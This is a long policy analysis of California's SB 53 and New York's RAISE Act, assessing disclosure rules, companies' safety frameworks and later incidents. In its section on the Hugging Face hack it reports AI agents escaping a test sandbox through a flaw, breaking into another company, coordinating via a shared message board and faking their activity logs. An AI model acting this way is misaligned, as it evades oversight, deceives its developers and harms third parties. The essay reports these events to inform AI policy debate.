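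If alignment is easy, most developers will manage it with or without SB 53. If nobody can solve it in time, accurate reports will reveal a danger that only stopping could remove. Disclosure can help most in the cases between these, where a careful developer would succeed and a careless one would fail, and where outsiders can tell the two apart from what developers publish. MIRI's researchers think it most likely that nobody can solve alignment in time. An incrementalist who gives the middle cases a substantial probability should expect the same law to help more.

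### Whether disclosure changes incentives

The premise about competition assumes that developers will keep behaving much as they do now. Supporters of disclosure think publicity can change that behavior. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 critique of SB 53 from Stanford Law School, lays out the theory before rejecting it. In this theory, once companies have to reveal their risks, investors and customers can abandon the reckless ones, shareholders can demand reform, and managers will behave better to protect their company's reputation, all without the state having to judge whether any particular model is safe.

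The critique cites financial disclosure before the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements and nutrition labels as counterexamples. These show that disclosure can fail to prevent a bad outcome, but not how much worse the outcome would have been without it. A stronger reason for doubt is that disclosure relies on people who can understand a company's report, object to it and hurt the company. Investors who backed a company because it might build superintelligence first may not punish it for moving quickly.

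Disclosure could also reduce racing between developers. A company that would take more care if it trusted its rivals to do the same can now read the frameworks that the law requires those rivals to follow. Barnett and Scher's list of ways to reduce racing includes companies signalling their compliance to one another, and mandatory versions of the safety policies that developers had adopted voluntarily.

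SB 53 provides only weak assurance of this kind, because a rival can loosen its framework or decide that it would rather pay a fine than fall behind. If the closest Chinese developer is six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, American companies could also feel they have to hurry even if they fully reassured each other.

The duty to comply may also discourage precise promises. A developer that commits to stop training when a model passes a particular test can break the law by continuing, while a commitment to "consider appropriate measures" would be hard to violate. Measurements of the published frameworks can help show whether companies have made them vaguer in response.

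A company can also keep its risk reports reassuring without lying. Barnett and Scher worry about sandbagging, by which they mean that a developer makes little effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, gives outside testers a weaker version, or skips the tests most likely to produce bad news. SB 53's ban on misleading statements should deter some of this. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or how hard to try, so a company could test half-heartedly and publish the reassuring results, as long as it followed its own framework and didn't mislead readers about what it had done.

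Supporters of the bill compared it with having almost no rules. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who believes that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future, said in a California Senate press release that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, and he urged Newsom to sign. By that comparison, the law is worthwhile if it makes even some developers somewhat more careful, which seems likely. A company that has to describe its safeguards publicly and can be fined for ignoring them has another reason to maintain them.

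### What Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing

People who don't want a halt have also concluded that SB 53 leaves serious dangers in place. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the law "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". ARI was arguing against making SB 53 the national standard, which gave it a reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but most of its criticisms are about the statute's text, which readers can check.

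ARI's first complaint was that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. The Attorney General has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, so ARI expected enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. It quoted the expert report Newsom commissioned, which said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited how tobacco companies had distorted public understanding of the evidence against them. The experts had wanted independent verification of companies' claims.

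Checking whether companies keep their commitments would achieve little if the commitments required little, and SB 53 sets no minimum for them. ARI observed that a company could in effect publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The company could then do almost nothing and still comply with the law.

The most important omission for loss of control is that companies have no statutory duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they have found, even in a model already in use. ARI contrasted this with the RAISE Act before its amendment, which required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

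ARI also wanted a federal agency to have the power to update the rules and respond to emergencies. California can amend its law fairly easily, but Congress may take years to revise a statute even when members broadly agree. If officials learned that a catastrophe was imminent, they would need authority to act at once.

These additions would answer some of MIRI's objections. Inspectors could catch sandbagging, a minimum standard would make empty frameworks unlawful, and a duty to mitigate would mean that incident reports led to some action. But these measures would not solve alignment. Scher and colleagues reject tight regulation and licensing as a substitute for a halt partly because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either. ARI suggested basing standards on the industry's best practices, but if MIRI is right, even those would be inadequate for superintelligence.

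That objection is weaker against a regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers. An official doesn't need to know how to build a safe superintelligence to refuse permission to anyone who can't show that theirs is safe. If MIRI is right that nobody can, this licensing rule would work as a halt within the country that adopted it. An incrementalist and a halt advocate could both support the rule while disagreeing about whether any developer would ever qualify. They would still have to deal with developers in other countries.

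### Whether a halt needs disclosure first

Governments can't enforce a halt without knowing who is training which models, and advocates of gradual regulation can argue that disclosure laws start to provide that information. Two of MIRI's own researchers, Barnett and Scher, have made part of this argument. They ask which light-touch measures would make it easier to build an off switch later, and give "visibility and transparency reporting requirements" as an example. They also list, as an open research question, what kinds of transparency governments and the public should have into private AI development.

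The draft treaty contains similar ideas. Scher and colleagues include regular, confidential information sharing between AI companies and key officials among the measures that governments could take immediately. An appendix describes a hypothetical route to the full treaty that starts with limited public disclosures and early tracking of chips, then moves to advance notice of major training runs, and only later reaches binding limits. In their commentary on the treaty's rules for chips, they note that arms-control agreements often begin by requiring countries to declare what they possess, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did with warships.

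SB 53 supplies only a little of the information a halt would need. Inspectors would want to know where the chips are, who is about to start a large training run and which methods the run will use. California instead collects companies' own accounts of their risks and safeguards. The confidential reports on internal models come closest to what inspectors would need, because they can reveal work the public has not seen. But those reports go to a state emergency office, and federal officials would negotiate a treaty. New York's register of developers will add little.

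An earlier proposed federal rule on reporting by developers of advanced models and owners of computing clusters was closer to what a halt requires. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists a response to the proposal. Inspectors could start from a register of large clusters, but neither 2025 law creates one.

The laws may therefore help a future halt mainly by providing experience and evidence. Officials will learn to read risk assessments, employees will have a protected way to report danger, and a frightening report could persuade politicians who would ignore a warning from MIRI. But more information could also make a government want to race. Barnett and Scher ask whether companies will tell the government if they find that their systems are dangerous, and whether that would be good. They don't explain why it might not be, but their other scenarios suggest a reason. Officials who learned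 how powerful an unreleased model was might stop its development, or they might start a US National Project, which Barnett and Scher also rate as having a high risk of losing control.

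## What developers disclosed and revised under the laws

SB 53 can hold a developer to its safety framework only if the framework makes specific commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect. The companies had written them voluntarily after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so the results are a baseline and can't show the law's effects.

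Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI took their standard from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They turned it into 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored every company on every criterion and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

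Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have scored much higher by adopting commitments their competitors had already made. The gap was widest in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

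The frameworks were weak on the subjects that matter most to halt advocates. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". For loss of control, most companies described open research directions instead of safeguards. This is consistent with MIRI's claim that no developer knows how to control a superintelligence, since a company with a working method would have good reason to advertise it. It is also consistent with companies believing the danger is years away and not having written their plans yet.

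Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. This wording commits them to so little that it would be hard to violate.

Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment appeared in the document, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't measure how safe a company is, and the company may do more or less than it writes down. They acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The written text is still the right thing to examine when judging whether SB 53 binds anyone, because the state can enforce a framework only as the company wrote it.

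### How developers revised their frameworks

Companies also revise these documents. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) asked whether a reader could learn what had changed from a company's own account of the revision. Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks from all twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit, then compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven of those developers. The comparison produced 710 entries, each tracing one commitment.

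A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then read the company's changelog, announcement or marked-up text. Under the strict standard, a change was silent unless a reader could learn from that document that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Under the lenient standard, it was silent only if the document did not mention even the general type of commitment.

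| Zhu's measure | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Silent changes, strict standard | 64% | 252 of 392 |
| Silent changes, lenient standard | 30% | 118 of 392 |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 75% | 230 of 306 |
| Silent changes (strict), revisions before 1 January 2026 | 60% | 92 of 153 |
| Silent changes (strict), revisions after that date | 67% | 160 of 239 |

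The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, slightly under half of all material changes loosened a commitment or moved it out of the framework.

Under the strict standard, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments and 52 per cent of those that strengthened them. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies that weakened a commitment were about as likely to mention the general subject, but less likely to make clear that they had weakened it. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by AI progress reaching about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta, by contrast, listed in its changelog that it had changed its response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

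Zhu was the only author, and a version of Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed the disputed entries, but no other person coded any of them independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty, they agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but their agreement about which changes the company had announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient figure fell from 53 per cent to 30 as Zhu re-examined disputed entries, while the strict figure moved only from 67 to 64, so the strict figure is more reliable. Anthropic was one of the companies studied, although its revisions were about average on the strict measure.

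The study can't establish what effect SB 53 had, because only eight pairs had an account to check, three from before the law took effect and five from after, and the two groups contain different mixtures of companies. The rise from 60 to 67 per cent could easily be chance. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from it, but argues that the law has the wrong requirement. Companies must justify material changes, but they can explain why they revised a framework without listing what they revised. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. The Legislature could easily add that duty, and it would help outsiders notice when a company weakened a promise, though it wouldn't prevent the company from doing so.

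Zhu found no account for four of the twelve pairs, all from xAI. In June 2026, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a particular test and adopted a general standard of acceptable risk instead. SB 53 required xAI to justify the change only if its revenue made it a large frontier developer and the document containing the limit was its framework under the law. Zhu doesn't allege that xAI breached the law.

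### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it first published in 2023. The first version committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the required safety procedures. According to Zhu, Anthropic softened that sentence in 2024 without mentioning the change in its account of the revision. It kept a narrower promise, writing that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed a higher level of security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that level.

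The 2026 version replaced this with a conditional promise. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has "a significant lead".

Under SB 53, Anthropic probably had to do very little to drop its pledge to pause. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could differ from what the law required. If the pledge appeared only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could drop it without justifying the change to the state or the public. If the compliance framework also contained the pledge, Anthropic had to publish the new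 text and its reasons within 30 days, but did not need anyone's approval. In either case, the ban on misleading statements would have stopped Anthropic from advertising a pledge it no longer intended to keep.

In a post arguing for "more realistic unilateral commitments", Anthropic explained why it dropped the pledge. It had written in its earlier announcement that SB 53 would ensure that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly", but the law may have had nothing to do with its decision to explain this change publicly. By Zhu's count, the revision also contained 27 material changes that Anthropic's account did not identify even in general terms, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

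Another change moved a detailed commitment to security audits into the compliance framework and made its wording vaguer. The commitment is now weaker, but SB 53 requires Anthropic to keep it. Zhu also found that Anthropic had issued four versions of the compliance framework by July 2026 and withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

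The company with the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it is ahead of its rivals. Halt advocates can cite this as a strong illustration of their claim about competition. Incrementalists can answer that this is why the rules should be mandatory, since a company has less reason to fear losing to a less careful rival if the law restrains both, although SB 53 doesn't restrain them in that way.

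### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project claimed that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

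Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied it was "confident in our compliance". In its view, the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and tests suggested that this model lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model.

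Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. If a developer can publish its preferred reading of a vague promise on the day the promise would apply, the duty to comply with a framework becomes much weaker. A court could decide that such a clarification changes the framework and therefore needs a justification, or that the original wording already allowed that reading.

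The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It was still acquiring the staff and expertise to run one. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. His office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images, which shows that it could act quickly on AI when the harm was visible.

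It is hard to tell whether anyone has taken action against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. In September Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, published a long account of SB 53's first months that mentioned no fine or lawsuit under the law. An investigation could still be under way without the public knowing. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

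Both camps can cite the complaint. Without SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary promise, but now the company has to defend its reading of its own document as a matter of law. However, Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". If the state can't enforce even that minimum, there is little reason to expect the law to restrain a developer that badly wants to release something.

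### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers. The models were supposed to reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages, but they found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

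Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own models. According to Mission Local, an investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

Few incidents would fit SB 53's description of loss of control more closely than this hack, but California officials say OpenAI didn't have to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody had died or been injured. There was also no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

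A model's deception of its developer can count even if it causes no harm, but KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. That may be right, but it is arguable. The exclusion covers a test designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to provoke hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the faked logs fell outside it. The state would still have to show that the logs revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The office evidently didn't take this view, and no court has considered it.

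OpenAI may have told the state anyway. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but didn't name the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers developers a confidential channel for incident reports. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, those reports and the summaries of internal risk are exempt from public records requests. The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI filed a voluntary report or what the office already knew about these models.

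Soon after the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cited a Politico report that none of these incidents had triggered SB 53. OpenAI did publish what had happened at Hugging Face. But in September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed, so voluntary disclosure evidently misses serious incidents.

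A broader reporting duty might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI didn't know about it until after Hugging Face had stopped it, and a 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to report it after the news was public. The events of May better support such a duty. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month, and under a rule covering near misses during testing, officials could have received a warning weeks before the attack. They would still have had to understand the warning and persuade OpenAI to act, because SB 53 gives them no power to stop a test.

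Other state officials used older laws. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop running such tests until it could show that it could control them. Bonta has also announced an investigation of the hack. These officials can pursue a company after an incident whether or not SB 53 required a report, although they learned of this one because the companies involved disclosed it publicly.

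On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, called for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections to stop models from getting around internal controls. These measures address what went wrong in July more directly than a paperwork requirement would. But the state would learn nothing from this monitoring unless the amendment also widened what developers must report.

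OpenAI has commercial reasons to ask California for more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says such rules could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary.

### Who did the verifying

On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment published the fullest incrementalist assessment of SB 53's first year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), with Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Making companies reveal what they know should help governments choose better. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and says California must make sure it receives enough information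 about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the state's emergency office.

The Carnegie report also says that this approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. Events so far fit that claim poorly. They have gone much as ARI predicted when it complained that nobody would systematically check compliance. In 2026 a watchdog group made the first allegation, a hacked company detected the most serious incident, and reporters uncovered another. METR could investigate the attack only with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. It could review just 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

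Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators cut whistleblower protection for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can stop them from reporting what they find. They also report a survey of frontier laboratory employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the whistleblowing group that ran the survey, and the employees who answered may be unusually worried.

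FLI saw the year as a retreat on safety. According to KQED, its latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain danger points. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, told KQED that people would probably call the Hugging Face attack "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and expect indictments or sanctions if a foreign state had carried it out.

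On the public evidence, halt advocates have the stronger argument about SB 53 as written. It let developers loosen their promises, and state officials concluded that it didn't cover the escape at OpenAI. Incrementalists reasonably answer that these are defects in a first draft and that the Legislature now knows about them. Neither camp can see the confidential reports, through which the law may have helped, and nobody knows what the companies would have published or weakened without it.

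New York's law follows California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would probably not have to be reported there either, unless the state's new office uses its rule-making power to require reports of such escapes.

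## What the laws' passage showed about political will

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, on 12 June 2025, would probably have required OpenAI to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, reportable incidents in that version included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. An incident had to give demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of serious harm, but it didn't have to kill or injure anyone.

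Neither that version nor SB 1047 became law, so each state's law on frontier models is weaker than the bill its legislature first passed. People can take this as evidence for or against the feasibility of strong regulation. FLI took the signing of SB 53 as evidence of growing demand for regulation. A sceptic can answer that the laws passed because their sponsors had weakened them.

### The Future of Life Institute's reading

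On 3 October 2025, four days after Newsom signed SB 53, FLI published *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, a statement by its head of US policy. Kleinman (2025) called the signing "a landmark moment" and wrote that demand for stronger AI legislation "continues to grow". He cited polling in which 82 per cent of Republicans agreed there should be limits on what AI is allowed to do, and more than 70 per cent of voters supported government action to set safety standards. He also cited the US Senate's 99-to-1 vote that summer against stopping states from regulating AI. He added that "more work remains" and that states would have to keep regulating AI until there were strong federal standards.

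Others read the signing in much the same way. Axios (2025) reported in *Newsom signs major California AI bill* that the law "shows the appetite to regulate AI at the state level". On the day of the signing, Gounardes and Bores (2025), the New York legislators who sponsored the RAISE Act, said in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* that California had made clear that safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible".

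Kleinman's evidence doesn't depend on the signing, though. The Senate voted months earlier, and the polls almost certainly came before the signing too, so he could have cited the same figures if Newsom had vetoed the bill. Those figures are evidence about public opinion, whereas the signing showed that a governor with presidential ambitions was willing to approve a disclosure law.

The polls also measure whether voters agree that AI needs limits, but not how much the issue matters to them. A voter who agrees may never call a legislator about it, and could have anything from a warning label to a ban in mind. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Adam Kovacevich said that AI was "still not in the top 10 of voters' concerns", according to KALW's *Some AI experts argue Newsom executive order falls short on oversight* (2026). Kovacevich heads the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry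 group that had urged Newsom to veto SB 53, so he has an interest in playing down voters' concern. If he is right, a politician who weakens an AI bill will probably lose few votes over it.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ten-year moratorium on state AI enforcement was less decisive than the count suggests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described Senator Ted Cruz as having "narrowly failed" to attach the moratorium to federal budget legislation. A lopsided final count can hide a close fight, because few senators want to be on record supporting a proposal that is clearly going to lose. The vote also only left states free to act, and a senator could defend that freedom while disliking everything in SB 53. Supporters of preemption then tried to put it in the annual defence bill and failed again, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating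 AI*.

A poll reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* is better evidence of what voters thought, because it measured their views on the moratorium directly. Half of Republican voters opposed it and 30 per cent supported it. That is a clear lead for letting states regulate, but the poll doesn't show how strict voters wanted the states to be.

### What the earlier bills would have required

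Legislators had already softened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom. According to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the original bill would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in 2024 that he had accepted changes largely to improve the bill's chances. "I’m not interested in passing a symbolic bill," he added. The version that Newsom vetoed still required much more than SB 53 does.

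| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity, ability to shut the model down fully | None | None | None |
| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Unlawful | Lawful unless the developer's own framework rules it out | Unlawful | Lawful unless the developer's own framework rules it out |
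| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | None |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was the most important loss. In the June version of the RAISE Act, it covered models that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of doing $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or autonomous crime. A developer whose tests revealed such a risk would have had to hold the model back and reduce the risk. Gluck notes that the Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, so the state might have been able to block a release.

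The ban would have been much weaker than a halt. Developers could have kept training larger models, and they would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. But they would have had to meet a standard set by the state, whereas SB 53 lets a company choose its own.

SB 1047's maximum penalties rose with the cost of training the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the least expensive the bill covered, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, the same as in the June RAISE Act. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million for either model.

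SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the Legislature. Besides cutting the audit requirement, legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made developers' reports on internal models confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier version applied the full safety requirements to smaller companies, but legislators eased those duties, partly at the industry's request (Gizmodo, *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the law became weaker after industry lobbying. Newsom said, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry", though he did not specify which bill he meant (Bloomberg Government, *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI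 Sector*, 2025).

In New York, most of the weakening came at the end, when Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text modelled on SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The next day, a group of New York parents asked her to sign the Act as the legislature had passed it. Some of them had lost children to what their letter, published by Tech Oversight (2025), called the harms of AI chatbots and social media. Hochul insisted on her changes, which she had proposed after the technology industry had lobbied, according to Ha (2025) in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

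Gounardes and Bores had welcomed SB 53 as proof that New York could act, and within three months Hochul was using it to replace their own bill. It's hard to know whether California's law hurt them more than it helped. Without it, Hochul might have accepted more of their text, or she might have vetoed the bill.

Some of the changes made the RAISE Act stronger. The final version counts a risk to more than 50 people as catastrophic, where the June version required 100. It also covers models that evade their developers' control and risks from models used only inside a company. Developers must publish a report on each new model, and a new state office can add reporting duties. The final version requires more disclosure than the June version but drops the rule that barred the release of some models.

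### Why passage says little about stronger bills

Sponsors usually cut a bill until it has enough support to pass. Enacted laws are therefore a biased sample of what legislators have tried to do, because they leave out the provisions that met the most resistance. Someone who looks only at enacted laws will see plenty of willingness to regulate and may not notice that it stopped at disclosure.

Wiener's office revised SB 53 to follow the report of Newsom's own experts more closely, according to Lima-Strong. KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Before the signing, the Center for AI Safety predicted that SB 53 was more likely than SB 1047 to become law because it required only transparency and drew on the experts' report.

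The signing revealed little about the prospects of stricter bills, as a simple invented example illustrates. Suppose a governor will sign any bill up to some limit of strictness between 0 and 10, and an observer considers every limit equally likely. The observer gives a bill of strictness 7 a 30 per cent chance of being signed. If the governor signs a bill of strictness 2, his limit must be at least 2, and the chance for the stricter bill rises only to 37.5 per cent.

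If the governor has also vetoed the bill of strictness 7, his limit must lie between 2 and 7. The observer should then give a bill of strictness 4 a 60 per cent chance of being signed. This is the same chance it had before the governor decided on either bill, so the veto has cancelled the increase that came from the signature.

In the model, the sponsor chooses how strict to make the bill without knowing how strict a bill the governor would sign. Wiener had a fairly good idea, so Newsom's signature revealed even less about political will than it would in the model. How much Wiener had to remove is better evidence, and he removed nearly everything that would have directly constrained developers.

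Incrementalists can reasonably reply that SB 53 still met opposition. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA, asked for a veto. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) complained that the law regulated how companies develop AI. OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked Newsom in August to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they met certain other standards, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Wiener argued in February 2026 that such opposition showed the law was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

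SB 1047 had faced much heavier opposition than SB 53. The New Republic reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047, and eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and Meta called it "a positive step" afterward. According to The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law*, large companies already did many of the things the law requires, such as publishing reports on new models. Passing SB 53 took some political will, but far less than SB 1047 would have needed.

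The failed bills offer more encouragement to supporters of strong regulation than the enacted ones do. Both legislatures passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and in both states the governor kept it from becoming law. A halt advocate who thinks that politicians will never restrict AI developers has to explain those votes. One explanation is that legislators vote for strict bills more freely when they expect the governor to block or soften them. Another is that they wanted the ban to become law, in which case a different governor might be enough to get one enacted.

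### What moved Newsom in 2026

The limit of what a governor will accept can also change. In March 2026 Newsom told Axios (2026), "I'm not a 'doomer,'" and said he believed in guardrails. Axios described him as wanting to shape AI through regulation rather than halt its development. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that on 18 September, two years after rejecting tougher legislation, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules for AI. In the order, he asked experts to consider an emergency shut-off for AI systems, which resembles the shutdown requirement in the bill he had vetoed.

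Newsom attributed his change of pace mainly to one incident, telling Politico, "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this" (republished in California Political Review as *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI*, 2026). He also blamed the Trump administration for doing nothing. He may have had other reasons, since he was a likely presidential candidate and his rivals were announcing their own positions on AI. Still, his account suggests that one serious incident improved the prospects of strong rules in California more than anything the passage of SB 53 had revealed about public demand.

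The selection effect remained. Earlier that month Newsom had signed two bills on independent verification of AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed both, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The companies had also moved towards regulation, so the bills are evidence that more could now pass, but not that California would impose a rule over the companies' united opposition.

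On 18 November the state published recommendations that included a proposal closer to what halt advocates want. It would give the state standby power to cap automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors, once such research created a material risk of catastrophe. But AI Special Session's *Newsom*, on the website of a campaign that wants the cap immediately, quotes the recommendations as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." A week later Newsom was still urging legislators to pass new AI rules before he left office, though he expected his successor to do it if they didn't, KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reported.

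### Praising SB 53 while asking for a prohibition

In October 2025, the same month as Kleinman's statement, FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. SB 53 would let a company build it as long as the company published the required documents and followed them. It can look odd for one organisation to celebrate that law and call for the prohibition within a few weeks.

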